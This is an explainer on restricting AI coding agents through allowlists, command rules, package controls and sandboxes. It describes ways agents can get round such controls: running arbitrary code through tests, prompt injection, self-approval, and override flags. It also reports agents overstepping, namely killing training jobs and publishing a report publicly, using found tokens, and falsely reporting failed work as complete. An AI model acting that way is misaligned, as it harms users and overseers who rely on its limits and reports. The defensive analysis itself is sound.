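Successful runs can be harder to investigate because App Control doesn't log allowed programs by default. An administrator can turn on event 3090, which identifies files that ran only because of a managed installer or a good reputation.

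On a Mac, Santa's status command shows how many compiler rules there are and how many local rules Santa has created from them. Both counts are zero in a 2020 example from the University of Utah. If a machine has a compiler rule but the count of local rules stays at zero after a build, transitive allowlisting may be off, in which case Santa treats the compiler rule as an ordinary allow rule and the new program like any other. It may also be that the compiler rule names a tool that isn't the last to write the file.

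On Linux, fapolicyd's default rules create an audit event for each denial. The Linux audit system records the full event only if it has at least one rule of its own loaded, and before kernel version 6.3 it could not record which fapolicyd rule caused the denial. An administrator can get the rule number by also sending denials to the system log.

### Figma's rollout

Figma's experience shows how these rules worked across a company. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Rolling Out Santa Without Freezing Productivity*, a summary of the company's own account, Figma took about three months to move all its laptops into Lockdown mode. It started with the people whose machines ran the fewest unknown programs:

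- The first 10% had run no unknown programs in the previous month.
- The groups that brought coverage to 25%, 50% and 70% had each run fewer than ten different unknown programs. At 70%, Figma also began putting all new employees' laptops in Lockdown mode.
- Engineers and data scientists made up the final 30%.
- At 98%, Figma paused for a month to investigate machines that had more than ten unknown programs or had gone back to monitor mode.

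During the rollout, anyone could return their machine to monitor mode with a Slack command. Figma withdrew that option when it reached 100%.

Figma's data scientists had trouble with Anaconda, a collection of Python software. Anaconda signed each Python program locally with an "ad hoc" signature, which does not identify a developer. The process also gave the same program a different digest on each machine, so Figma could not write one digest rule for everyone. Broad compiler or folder rules would have fixed this but weakened protection on every other laptop. Figma changed its rule server to give the more permissive rules only to the groups that needed them.

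The command `go run` compiles a Go program and immediately starts it. At Figma, the program could start before Santa had finished creating its rule, and Santa would then block it. Engineers worked around this by building the program first and running it with a separate command, or by adding a narrow folder rule. A team can tell its agent to build and run programs in separate steps, but the agent may still use `go run` unless something prevents it.

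Figma ended up with about ten compiler rules and 50 folder rules, and it aimed to reduce the number of folder rules. For 95% of users, Santa blocked no more than three or four programs a week. In more than 90% of blocks, users approved the program themselves through a Slack app, which first ran automated malware checks. Approvals took about three seconds to reach the laptop.

That process would work poorly for a busy coding agent. If Santa missed even a tenth of the 48 new programs in the hypothetical log, it would block about five a day, more than most Figma users saw in a week. Speeding up approvals might also create a new weakness, because an agent that can operate the developer's Slack account could approve its own programs. Santa's fingerprint and security key checks, by contrast, require a person to be present.

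### If the agent controls the source

The main objection to a compiler rule is that an agent that writes the source code also decides what the compiler produces. If hostile text on a web page leads the agent to write a program that steals passwords, the linker will create it and Santa will allow it. Session labels and conditions on folders or commands affect when the rule applies, but they do not make the source code safer.

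The objection also applies to code the agent did not write. An agent can download source code and compile it without reading it, and some packages compile part of their code during installation. Santa treats the output as a local build in both cases.

A compiler rule can still block programs that arrive already compiled. In Lockdown mode, Santa blocks an unknown downloaded program because no approved build tool wrote it on that machine. An attacker who controls an agent therefore can't have it download and run a new compiled tool. The attacker would have to use software already on the allowlist, or get the agent to write or download source code and build it. That extra work is unlikely to stop a capable agent, but the rule does block a common way of delivering malware.

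A compiler rule is the better choice where it is available, provided that the administrator approves the linker and does not give `codesign` the same trust unconditionally. A folder rule gives less protection because it would allow a downloaded program if the agent saved it in the allowed folder. The local rules that a compiler rule creates apply only on that machine, so the agent's build would need separate approval on a colleague's Mac in Lockdown mode.

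The rule also leaves a record of where the program came from. Santa's local rule shows that an approved tool wrote the file, and a log that includes the agent's session can connect the file to a particular task. An investigator can then distinguish a program built during that task from one that somebody downloaded. The agent may later change or delete the source, so the investigator cannot tell what the program was meant to do unless the team kept a copy of the source.

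On a laptop that a developer shares with an agent, these benefits probably justify a narrow compiler rule, because the alternative is often to take the machine out of Lockdown mode. But the rule covers only compiled programs. Santa creates no local rule for the Python script that compared the old and new invoices, and it keeps no comparable record of where the script came from.

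## Scripts, interpreters and lists of approved commands

Any script can get past an execution allowlist that checks only the interpreter, as the invoice script did in the billing example. Operating systems can narrow this gap if the interpreter checks each script before running it. Makers of coding agents instead use command rules, which apply to the wording of a command before any program starts.

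### Interpreters that check scripts

App Control's script enforcement works with interpreters that check a script's status with Windows before running it. Windows Script Host, which runs older VBScript and JScript files, blocks any script that the policy doesn't allow. PowerShell, the main scripting language for administering Windows, still runs such a script, but in Constrained Language Mode, where it can use PowerShell's built-in commands but can't call Windows functions directly, compile new code or use most of the .NET programming library. A script that the policy allows, usually because an approved publisher signed it, runs without these limits.

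Constrained Language Mode removes features that much PowerShell malware depends on. It does little to prevent damage from an agent's mistakes, because the built-in command for deleting a folder still works. It also applies to commands that the agent enters directly into PowerShell, so some legitimate work may fail until someone approves a script for it.

Not all interpreters check the scripts they run. The Windows command processor doesn't check batch files, although App Control does check the programs they start. Third-party interpreters check scripts only if their developers have added the feature. Python has had a hook for this since version 3.8, but an organisation has to build its own version of Python to use it.

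The Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* (2024) describes a newer check that any interpreter can adopt. The interpreter opens the script and has the kernel check whether that file would be allowed to run as a program. The kernel returns the result without starting anything. The interpreter can't have the kernel run the script instead, because the kernel might start a different interpreter. The patch description on Patchew, an archive of proposed changes to Linux, gives the example of `python script.sh`, which could start Bash.

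Administrators can turn on two settings for this check. Under `SECBIT_EXEC_RESTRICT_FILE`, interpreters should run only script files that pass. Under `SECBIT_EXEC_DENY_INTERACTIVE`, they should reject code that arrives in other ways, such as the throwaway probes an agent passes to Python as text. Both are optional, partly because many existing scripts lack execute permission and would otherwise stop working. The kernel doesn't enforce either setting, so an interpreter that ignores them runs code as before.

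The check tests only whether the machine's current policy would let the file run. On an ordinary Linux machine, the owner of a file can mark it as executable, so an agent could make its own scripts pass. The check restrains an agent only if the policy depends on something outside the agent's control, such as a signing key. A script could also change in the brief interval after the interpreter has checked it. A later proposal, Patchew's *Add O_DENY_WRITE (complement AT_EXECVE_CHECK)*, would let the interpreter block such changes.

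When Linux 6.14 introduced the check in March 2025, the standard releases of Python and Bash did not use it. Upgrading the kernel makes no difference to an interpreter that doesn't use the check. To find out whether a particular version does, a team can turn on the settings on a test machine and give the interpreter a script that the check should block.

Full support for script enforcement would bring back the 60 approval requests for scripts and probes in the hypothetical day's log. Script enforcement therefore suits a production server with a fixed set of scripts better than a machine where an agent writes new ones.

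### How agents match commands

A command rule is part of the coding agent's own software and determines whether a command line can run without a person's approval. Suppose the agent wants to run `make test && git push`, which tests the billing program and, if the tests pass, uploads the changes to a shared repository:

1. The AI model sends the text of the command to the agent software.
2. The software splits it into `make test` and `git push`.
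3. The software compares each part with its rules. In this example, one rule allows `make test` and another requires approval for `git push`.
4. The stricter result applies to the whole line, so the software asks the user.
5. If the user agrees, the software passes the line to the shell, which starts the programs. Any execution allowlist on the machine then makes its own checks.

Without the second step, a rule that allowed `make test` would also allow whatever came after it on the same line.

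*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents as of July 2026, using a circulated copy for Claude Code. The study and the makers' documentation show that OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode differ considerably.

Codex checks whether a command begins with the words in a rule. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex splits a compound command into parts only if the command consists of plain words joined by simple operators. If it contains variables, wildcards or other complex features, Codex treats the whole script as one command. A rule that allows one part then can't approve the rest, but a rule that forbids one part doesn't match either, so the decision depends on Codex's sandbox and approval settings. Rule authors can include examples of commands that should and shouldn't match,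 and Codex tests these when it loads the rules.

Claude Code matches the text of a command against allow and deny rules, in which an asterisk stands for any text. According to Anthropic's documentation, allow rules match more narrowly than deny rules. If a command begins by setting an environment variable, for example, a deny rule still matches whatever the variable is, but an allow rule matches only if Claude Code recognises the variable as safe. Anthropic warns that a deny rule covers the form of a command that the model usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program", so the same program may run if the agent invokes it in another way.

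Gemini CLI's rules can match either the start of a command or a pattern anywhere in it. Google's *Policy engine* explains that the tool also asks the user before running a command that redirects its output to a file, unless the matching rule explicitly permits this.

OpenCode parses each shell command. Barbaste and colleagues found that it uses an AI-generated dictionary of about 130 commands to decide how much to approve when a user chooses "always allow". If the user approves one `git commit` command this way, OpenCode saves a rule for `git commit` with any arguments instead of a rule for all of Git.

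The same rules can have different effects in different agents. Suppose a team denies every use of `aws`, Amazon's cloud command, but allows `aws s3 ls`, which lists stored files. Claude Code and Codex refuse to list the files, because deny rules take precedence in both. Gemini CLI applies whichever rule has the higher priority number, and OpenCode applies whichever comes last. A team that moves its rules to another agent should test them again.

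| Agent | Possible results | If rules conflict | If the user has added no rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Allow, prompt, forbidden | The strictest rule applies | Commands run in the sandbox; leaving it may need approval |
| Claude Code | Allow, ask, deny | Deny comes first, then ask, then allow | Manual mode asks, except for commands it recognises as read-only; auto mode uses an AI reviewer |
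| Gemini CLI | Allow, ask, deny | The highest priority applies | Asks before shell commands |
| OpenCode | Allow, ask, deny | The last matching rule applies | Allows shell commands |

OpenCode's defaults are the most permissive. According to Barbaste and colleagues, in July 2026 it asked before reading files that commonly hold passwords and before working outside the project folder. According to OpenCode's newer *Permissions*, it still asks before reading those files but lets the agent leave the project folder without asking.

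### Who can change the rules

Users often change the rules while answering an approval prompt. All four agents let a user approve a command for future sessions as well as for the current one. Claude Code can save up to five new rules from a single compound command. Codex can suggest a rule, which OpenAI advises users to review carefully before accepting.

A project can also come with its own rules, which is risky if a stranger wrote them. Codex ignores a project's rules until the user trusts the project. Claude Code applies a project's deny and ask rules immediately, but applies the allow rules only after the user accepts them. Gemini CLI has a level for project rules that currently does nothing.

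Administrators can overrule users in all four agents, though in different ways. In Gemini CLI, a rule's priority is its level number plus a fraction from 0 to 0.999. Administrator rules are at level 5 and user rules at level 4, so the lowest administrator rule (5.000) outranks the highest user rule (4.999). However, Gemini CLI ignores the rules in its standard administrator folder if ordinary users can write to that folder, so a mistake in its permissions could switch off the company's policy.

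Codex administrators can impose restrictive rules, and OpenCode's organisation-wide policies can block commands but never approve them. Claude Code's managed settings take precedence over all other settings and can exclude all other permission rules. If there are neither managed settings nor a Team or Enterprise login, an add-on called a mod can approve an action that a deny rule would block. According to University of Vermont guidance, users can't override a managed deny rule, but they can let commands in Claude Code's sandbox read more files.

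### Permission to edit plus permission to test

The main argument against command rules is that test runners and build tools exist to run code from the project. Suppose an agent can edit the billing program's files, and a command rule lets it run `make test` without asking:

1. The agent writes a new test, which its permission to edit files covers.
2. The agent runs `make test`. The command is the same as it was yesterday, so the rule matches.
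3. `make` reads a project file to find out what to run. The test runner then loads the tests and the program.
4. The code in those files runs with all the access that the agent's account has.

An agent that is allowed to edit files and run the tests can run any code, because it can put that code in a test. An execution allowlist could still block a newly compiled program, unless a compiler rule allowed it. A test written in Python would run in the existing interpreter, so there would be no new program to block.

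Better parsing can't solve this problem, because the command line contains nothing suspicious. An attentive person who sees only `make test` in a prompt can't tell what the tests do either.

In Claude Code, a user can create this combination at two ordinary prompts, by allowing file edits for the rest of the session at one and permanently allowing the test command at the other. Anthropic's example prompt offers to save a rule for `npm test`, which runs whatever test script the project defines.

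OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice, recommends in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* close review of any file that "executes automatically during build, install, test, or deploy". A team could also stop the agent from editing build files. That would block some ways to run unapproved code, but the tests and the program itself also contain code that runs, and an agent that can't edit either can't do its job.

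The same argument applies to file permissions. A rule in Claude Code can stop its built-in tools and some recognised commands from reading a password file, but according to Anthropic, the rule doesn't stop a Python script from opening the file. The agent's test code might even change the user's command rules if the account it runs under can write to the files that contain them. Confinement by the operating system can prevent this because it applies to every program the agent starts.

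The developers of another agent, Pi, have largely given up on built-in controls for a similar reason. They argue in Pi's documentation that a partial sandbox inside the agent "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Barbaste and colleagues found that Pi runs its built-in tools with all the user's permissions and without asking first.

### Accidents and approval fatigue

Command rules are still useful because most harmful commands probably don't come from an agent that is trying to evade the rules. An agent that misreads its task may well write a destructive command in the usual form, which a simple rule can catch. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, refuses commands that match any of twelve patterns for catastrophic commands, such as wiping a disk, even if the user has turned off approval prompts.

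Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three actions that its AI reviewer stopped inside the company. In one, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand groups of containers and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. A rule requiring approval for kill and delete commands could have caught this. In another, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public site instead. A rule that allowed the upload tool might have missed this, because the problem was the destination.

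Command rules also reduce the number of prompts. People who face too many tend to stop reading them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless.

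Anthropic's controlled study is more informative. The company gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced the text of one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after at least 50 earlier prompts. Testers who weren't working on their own code may have been less careful than developers normally are, and Anthropic published the results to support its alternative to prompts. Still, the decline during a session is a good reason to avoid asking about every routine command.

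Many people respond to permission prompts by writing rules that are far too broad. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic says 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python with any arguments, which it considers much the same in practice. The company doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. 25% of interactive sessions began with permission prompts turned off.

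Both Anthropic and OpenAI now let a second AI model review actions in place of the user. In Claude Code's auto mode, deny and ask rules still apply, but the software ignores any allow rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code. In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The reviewer can also use facts that aren't in the command line, such as whether a `git push` would send code to a public repository.

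Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures are weaker evidence than the experiment because users of the two modes may have been doing different work.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar feature in Codex, in which a separate agent reviews requests to go beyond the sandbox. According to OpenAI, sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than with manual approval, and the reviewing agent approves around 99% of the requests it receives. The 99% figure doesn't show how often people would have approved the same requests.

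### Written instructions and enforced limits

Teams also try to control agents with rules files such as `AGENTS.md`, which give the AI model instructions but, unlike command rules, don't block anything. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) examined 6,145 agent configuration files from a sample of 10,008 public GitHub repositories and found that only 31, about 0.5%, declared permissions. By comparison, 33% of the repositories' workflow files for GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated builds, declared them.

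The survey probably understates how many developers use command rules. Madatha calls the detection method "fragile", and some of the file formats have no syntax for permissions. Claude Code users can also keep their rules in personal settings files, which wouldn't normally appear in a public repository. Still, the result suggests an assessor can't rely on a project's shared configuration to show what its agents may do.

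Madatha has more confidence in another finding, that about 10% of the files were exact copies of files in unrelated repositories. Three quarters of the matching pairs crossed organisational boundaries. A team may therefore be using instructions written for a different project.

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested whether a rules file works as a security control. Dhuri preregistered the hypotheses and analysis, then gave Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode small programming tasks with a 278-word rules file, a neutral file of the same length, or neither. Dhuri turned off the agents' permission prompts, so the experiment didn't test command rules.

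Three of the agents also faced situations that might lead them to cross a boundary. For example, a service rejected a request, and the project's documentation mentioned an older route marked "do not use". In some runs, a filter with no AI model in it, outside the agent's control, blocked and recorded forbidden requests.

Agents attempted forbidden requests in 5 of 90 steps behind the filter, three of them without the rules file and two with it. All five attempts came from OpenCode running a DeepSeek model, and the filter blocked every request. With the neutral file and no filter, forbidden requests reached the test service in 7 of 45 runs, although the service rejected three of them.

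The experiment supports using an enforced filter, but it can't show whether the rules file changed the agents' behaviour at these boundaries. The numbers were too small, and because of a scripting error, Dhuri never ran the agents without the filter in the conditions needed for a direct comparison. One result hints at an effect. In all five runs without the rules file, OpenCode used an access token it found in the project. With the file, it tried once to use a forbidden token, and the filter stopped it.

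The rules file also unexpectedly lowered Codex's score on hidden tests from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. The file included an instruction to add a safeguard against repeated requests and another to do exactly what the task required. Codex added the safeguard even where the task didn't call for it, which broke the expected behaviour. In 11 of 36 steps, it reported that the work was complete when it had failed more than half of the hidden tests. A team that puts security instructions in a rules file should therefore check whether the agent still does its ordinary work correctly.

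### Testing whether a permission is necessary

An agent may have permissions that its work doesn't require. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find such permissions when a rules file asks for them. In its example, a developer wants the agent to rename a function, but the project's rules file also tells the agent to upload an archive to an outside computer.

Aletheia uses an AI model to translate the upload instruction into three permissions: to read the archive, run the transfer program and connect to the outside computer. It then runs the task four times, once with all three permissions and once with each one removed. A sandbox enforces the restrictions. Each run starts with the same project, and the same independent tests check the result.

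If the agent can rename the function without connecting to the outside computer, the connection is unnecessary, and Aletheia flags the rules file as suspicious. The tests must not come from the rules file, or an attacker could write tests that require the upload. Aletheia also checks that removing a permission removes the access, because another permission may cover the same file or computer.

Shi and colleagues tested Aletheia on 314 rules files with hostile instructions and 85 harmless ones. It detected every attack and wrongly flagged three harmless files. The average test took about 44 seconds and cost $0.22, so a team could run it whenever a rules file changes.

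The method finds only access that the task does not need. If a hostile instruction needed only access that the task also required, removing that access would make the task fail, and Aletheia would not flag the file. A permission that is unnecessary for renaming a function may be essential for the next task, so a team would need to test a realistic range of work before removing it permanently.

The same approach could help a team trim its command rules, for example by removing a network tool and checking whether the agent can still finish its usual tasks. It would probably not separate permission to edit from permission to test, because most programming tasks need both. Shi and colleagues include editing source files and running development tools in the basic permissions that every run keeps.

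## Controlling the packages an agent installs

A command rule that allows `npm install` without asking gives an agent a very wide choice of packages. npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript, downloads from a public registry that lists about 4.2 million package names. A team can limit the agent to a list of approved packages because a published package, unlike the agent's own code, exists before the agent requests it. A rule can identify the package exactly by its name, version and digest, so the approval will keep matching the same package.

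Other people have often used or examined the package too, but nobody is required to. Churilov (2026) notes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that anyone with an email address can publish on npm or PyPI, Python's public registry, and that neither reviews first-time uploads.

### What happens during an installation

Suppose an agent is writing a JavaScript version of the billing program and needs a library for decimal arithmetic:

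1. The agent adds the library to the project's manifest, a file that lists the packages the project uses directly. The entry often allows a range of versions.
2. npm picks a version from the registry. It then does the same for every package the library needs, and for every package those need in turn. These are indirect dependencies.
3. npm downloads them all and records their exact versions and digests in a lock file.
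4. Some packages have installation scripts, for example to compile part of the package. If npm runs one, the script has the same access as the agent's account.
5. The agent runs its tests, which load the library and some of its indirect dependencies.

Package code can run in both of the last two steps. An execution allowlist often misses it, because most of it is JavaScript that runs in an approved interpreter. Controls therefore need to act earlier, when npm chooses and downloads the packages.

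When an agent installs one package, it may also install dozens of dependencies. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) examined 50 popular projects from each of ten registries. The npm projects averaged 30.9 direct and 52.8 indirect dependencies. Java projects from the Maven registry averaged only 5.4 direct dependencies but 74.9 indirect ones.

### How often agents change dependencies

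Two studies of the same collection of agents' pull requests (proposed changes to a project) differ on how often agents add packages. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, searched 26,760 pull requests in four programming languages. Only 1.3% added a new dependency, but some of those added many, for a total of 2,128. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, found 53,277 dependency changes in 33,596 pull requests. About 24,000 of the changes (45%) were additions, and 25.5% were updates.

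That works out at about 8 additions per 100 pull requests in one study and 71 in the other. Singla and colleagues covered more languages, but this seems unlikely to explain a ninefold difference. Both teams found dependencies by pattern matching, which can miss entries or count them wrongly. A team can estimate how many approval requests to expect by counting the additions in its own log. The log will also include packages that the agent tried and removed before proposing its changes.

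Singla and colleagues also found that 2.46% of the versions agents added or updated to had vulnerabilities known at the time, compared with 1.64% for human developers, who may have been doing different work. For about 87% of the agents' vulnerable versions, a fixed version was already available, so an automatic check could have suggested it.

### Invented names and hijacked packages

AI models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register one of these names and wait for someone to install it, a tactic called slopsquatting. Churilov tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 on about 40,000 programming prompts each, and checked the package names in their answers against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the references were to packages that didn't exist when the model answered. All five models invented 104 of the same names, so one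 malicious package could reach users of several companies' models.

Earlier models invented package names at much higher rates. In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model in Churilov's test, had a rate of 4.8%. Smaller models may still do worse. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested models that run on a developer's own computer and found invented names in 0–10% of runs on routine prompts, but in 40–73% of runs on prompts designed to elicit them.

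An invented name is harmless until someone registers it, because the installation fails and the agent can look for the right package. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months, at least one of them with malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware. Churilov did not test agents that can search a registry, which may make fewer mistakes. However, a package that an agent finds by searching may still not be the one it needs.

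Attackers can reach far more people by hijacking packages already in use. The data company Databricks studied about 5,400 malicious npm packages published between December 2025 and October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study*. Hijacked packages made up only 7% of the total but more than 99% of the download exposure. Exposure is based on each package's monthly downloads, so it doesn't show how many people installed a malicious version.

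An attack in August 2026 began with the npm packages keyv, flat-cache and file-entry-cache, which together had more than 500 million weekly downloads. Raj (2026) reports in *npm malware compromises keyv and cacheable with 500m weekly downloads* that some malicious versions came through the project's normal publishing system and had valid signatures. The next day, Muncaster (2026) reported in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* that the attack had spread to more than 400 packages. An allowlist that approves packages only by name would have accepted every malicious version of the packages on it.

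### Internal registries

An internal registry is a company's own package server. If it serves only approved packages, the agent can't install a package whose name it invented or misspelled, even if an attacker has registered that name. Some internal registries fetch any package a user requests from the public registry and keep a copy, which creates a useful record but isn't an allowlist.

An internal registry can also stop dependency confusion, in which an attacker publishes a package on a public registry under the same name as a company's private one. A package manager that searches both registries may choose the attacker's version. Microsoft's *33 malicious npm packages abuse dependency confusion* (2026) describes packages whose names imitated those of real companies' internal packages. To prevent this, the internal registry must serve those names only from the company's own files. Stopping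 hijacked releases as well requires approving individual versions.

The drawback is that the agent's work stops whenever it needs a package the registry doesn't have. The agent may then try to install the package from a Git repository or a web link. npm version 12 blocks both by default, but the agent may be able to change that setting or download the files with another tool. The registry therefore reliably controls what the agent installs only if network limits block other sources. Even then, the agent may write its own version of a library, which nobody else has tested.

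### Lock files

Digest rules suit packages better than they suit the agent's own builds, because the contents of a published version should stay the same. When npm installs from a lock file, it compares each download with the recorded digest and rejects any file that differs, which stops someone from replacing the contents of an approved package. A lock file also keeps a routine installation from moving to a newer, hijacked version.

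A lock file gives no protection if the version it records was already malicious when the agent created the file. The security company Jscrambler had a similar problem in July 2026, when an attacker published malicious versions of its `jscrambler` package. Fortuna's *Security Incident Postmortem* explains that four helper packages specified version 8.18.0, which the attacker had published just before Jscrambler's own clean release. The company identified the four packages two days later.

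Lock files barely hinder an agent during ordinary work. The `npm ci` command installs exactly what the lock file lists and fails if the manifest doesn't match. A team could allow that command freely and require approval for any change to the lock file. Adding a single package can change hundreds of lines, so reviewers will need a tool that lists the new packages and versions.

Some projects have no lock file. According to Arafat, the standard tools for seven of the ten registries create one by default, but those for Maven, PyPI and NuGet (Microsoft's .NET registry) do not. Twist and Zhang found that agents specified a version for 75% of new dependencies, but that figure includes ranges such as "1.0 or later", which still allow a future hijacked release.

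### A minimum age for new releases

Package managers can also refuse any version published too recently. In *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn*, mcollina argues that a 24-hour delay works because registries remove most malicious versions within hours. The main JavaScript tools all added this setting between September 2025 and February 2026, according to a list by the programmer Willison. The npm alternative pnpm has applied a 24-hour delay by default since April 2026, as the blogger Robert notes, but npm's setting is off by default.

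The Jscrambler attack shows why a longer delay may be safer. The attacker published the first malicious version at 16:12 on 11 July, and Jscrambler released its final clean version three hours later. But npm didn't remove the malicious versions until about 41 hours after the first one appeared, a period that a seven-day delay would have covered. With a 24-hour delay, users would have depended on their package manager to avoid versions that Jscrambler had marked as deprecated.

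Malware could still be discovered if everyone waited to install new releases, because discovery doesn't depend only on victims. Automated notifications alerted Jscrambler's maintainers within seconds, and Databricks found malicious packages with a scanner. The delay gives people and tools like these time to find malware, but it can't help with any they miss.

Many projects that set a delay choose one week. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, studied 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates. Between July 2025 and April 2026, 135 of them adopted its delay setting. Of the configurations with a general delay, 64.3% used seven days. The study didn't measure how many attacks the delays stopped.

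A delay in Dependabot doesn't control what an agent installs directly, so the package manager needs a delay too, and it should cover indirect dependencies. Renovate, a similar update tool, gives npm a cutoff date when creating a lock file, which also excludes versions of indirect packages released after that date, according to its *Minimum release age* documentation.

These settings are easy to get wrong. npm measures the delay in days and pnpm in minutes, so a 7 copied from an npm configuration to a pnpm one sets a delay of seven minutes instead of seven days. Tanaka and colleagues found a project whose Dependabot delay had no effect because someone had misnamed the setting.

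The main drawback of a delay is that security fixes also arrive late. Teams need a way to make exceptions for urgent fixes, and AWS describes scripts that override the delay when a package has a known defect. Agents may also waste time working out why an installation failed. According to JFrog's *ARTIFACTORY* support page, pnpm and Yarn give specific error codes, but npm may show only a general failure that doesn't mention the delay. The page also describes a command-line option that overrides npm's setting for one installation. An agent that chooses its own options could use it, so it is better for the internal registry to withhold new versions.

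### Installation scripts

Until July 2026, npm ran dependencies' installation scripts automatically. Version 12 runs them only if the project allows them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). pnpm made a similar change in January 2025.

GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) describes how a developer lists the packages with pending scripts, then approves or denies each one. npm saves these decisions in `package.json`, the project's manifest. Since an agent usually has to edit that file to add a dependency, it could approve a script itself. A team should therefore check changes to these approvals separately, before an installation uses them.

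Blocking installation scripts stops a common method of attack. According to the Databricks study, attackers had added or changed these scripts in 78% of hijacked versions but in only 4% of packages they had created themselves, so blocking scripts does much less against invented names. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* describes a campaign that published its packages within 48 hours. The packages had no installation script, and the malware started when a program loaded them.

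Attackers can switch methods during a single attack. The first malicious versions of `jscrambler` ran during installation, but later ones ran when someone used the tool. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes another package, with millions of recorded downloads, that avoided installation scripts. An agent often tests a new package within minutes of installing it, so blocking installation scripts may delay an attack only briefly. Blocking them is more useful for indirect dependencies that the tests never load.

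npm 12 also blocks automatic compilation of packages that contain code in languages such as C++, so some legitimate packages stop working. The agent may not discover this until the tests try to load the missing compiled code.

### Requests for new packages

An agent needs a way to request packages that aren't on the allowlist. The request should include the exact name and version, the reason for choosing the package, and any installation script. Automatic checks can then determine whether the package has known malware or vulnerabilities, whether it was first published recently, and whether an approved package does the same job.

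If the package passes, a person decides whether the project needs it. This gives the team a chance to stop an agent that has invented a package name or followed hostile instructions from a web page. The agent must not be able to approve its own request. Waiting for approval can delay the work, although the agent can sometimes continue with another part of the task. If approval takes days, developers will probably push for a broader allowlist.

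### An example with 315 packages

Suppose a JavaScript project has 15 direct dependencies and 300 indirect ones. That ratio is high but within the range for 95% of Arafat's npm projects. Assume that six packages have installation scripts, one of them direct, and that a person needs ten minutes to review each package. The table compares requiring human review of every package with requiring it only for direct packages and those with installation scripts.

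| Group | Packages | Person reviews everything | Person reviews direct packages and scripts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct | 15 | 2.5 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Indirect, with a script | 5 | 50 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Indirect, without a script | 295 | About 49 hours | Automatic checks |
| Total | 315 | 52.5 hours | 3 hours 20 minutes |

The stricter rule also takes more review time at each update. If the agent updates one direct package and this changes 20 indirect ones, a person spends three and a half hours reviewing them all. Under the other rule, the review takes ten minutes unless one of the indirect packages has a script.

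The extra time would probably add little security. Databricks found signs of concealed code in 72% of the malicious packages, and a reviewer with ten minutes could easily miss that code. For indirect packages, it is better to require a matching digest, a seven-day delay and a check for known malware. This means the team accepts whichever indirect packages the maintainers of the direct ones chose, as long as they pass these checks.

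Another useful automatic check would hold any update that brings in a package name the project has never used. In March 2026, an attacker published malicious versions of axios, a popular package, from a hijacked account. Tanaka and colleagues note that these versions added a dependency that installed a program for controlling the victim's computer remotely. With this check, a project that already used axios could have caught the unfamiliar name before installing the package.

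## Confining the code that no list can judge

With an execution allowlist, an administrator decides which programs may run, but a list of approved packages can't cover a test program that the agent hasn't compiled yet. A sandbox lets such code run without anyone having to identify it, because the administrator instead decides what any program inside the sandbox can reach.

In the billing example, the agent could write its invoice script, run it and delete it without asking anyone. The sandbox would let the script read the invoices in the project folder but stop it from reading the developer's passwords or sending anything to an outside server. A mistake in the script could still ruin the invoices.

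*Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) sets out the limits of one such sandbox as four conditions. In slightly simplified notation, P is the program that the agent starts plus every program descended from it, W is the workspace, R is a set of read-only folders, and T is a time limit:

```
writes(P) ⊆ W
reads(P)  ⊆ W ∪ R
net(P)    = ∅
time(P)   ≤ T
```

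P can read only from the workspace and the read-only folders, and can write only to the workspace. It has no network connection and must finish within a time limit. These conditions don't depend on a program's name, digest or signer, so they stay the same however often the agent rebuilds its code.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk from an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do, which it calls the blast radius. A sandbox reduces the blast radius. Anthropic thinks better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, while the possible damage grows as agents get more access.

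### What to limit

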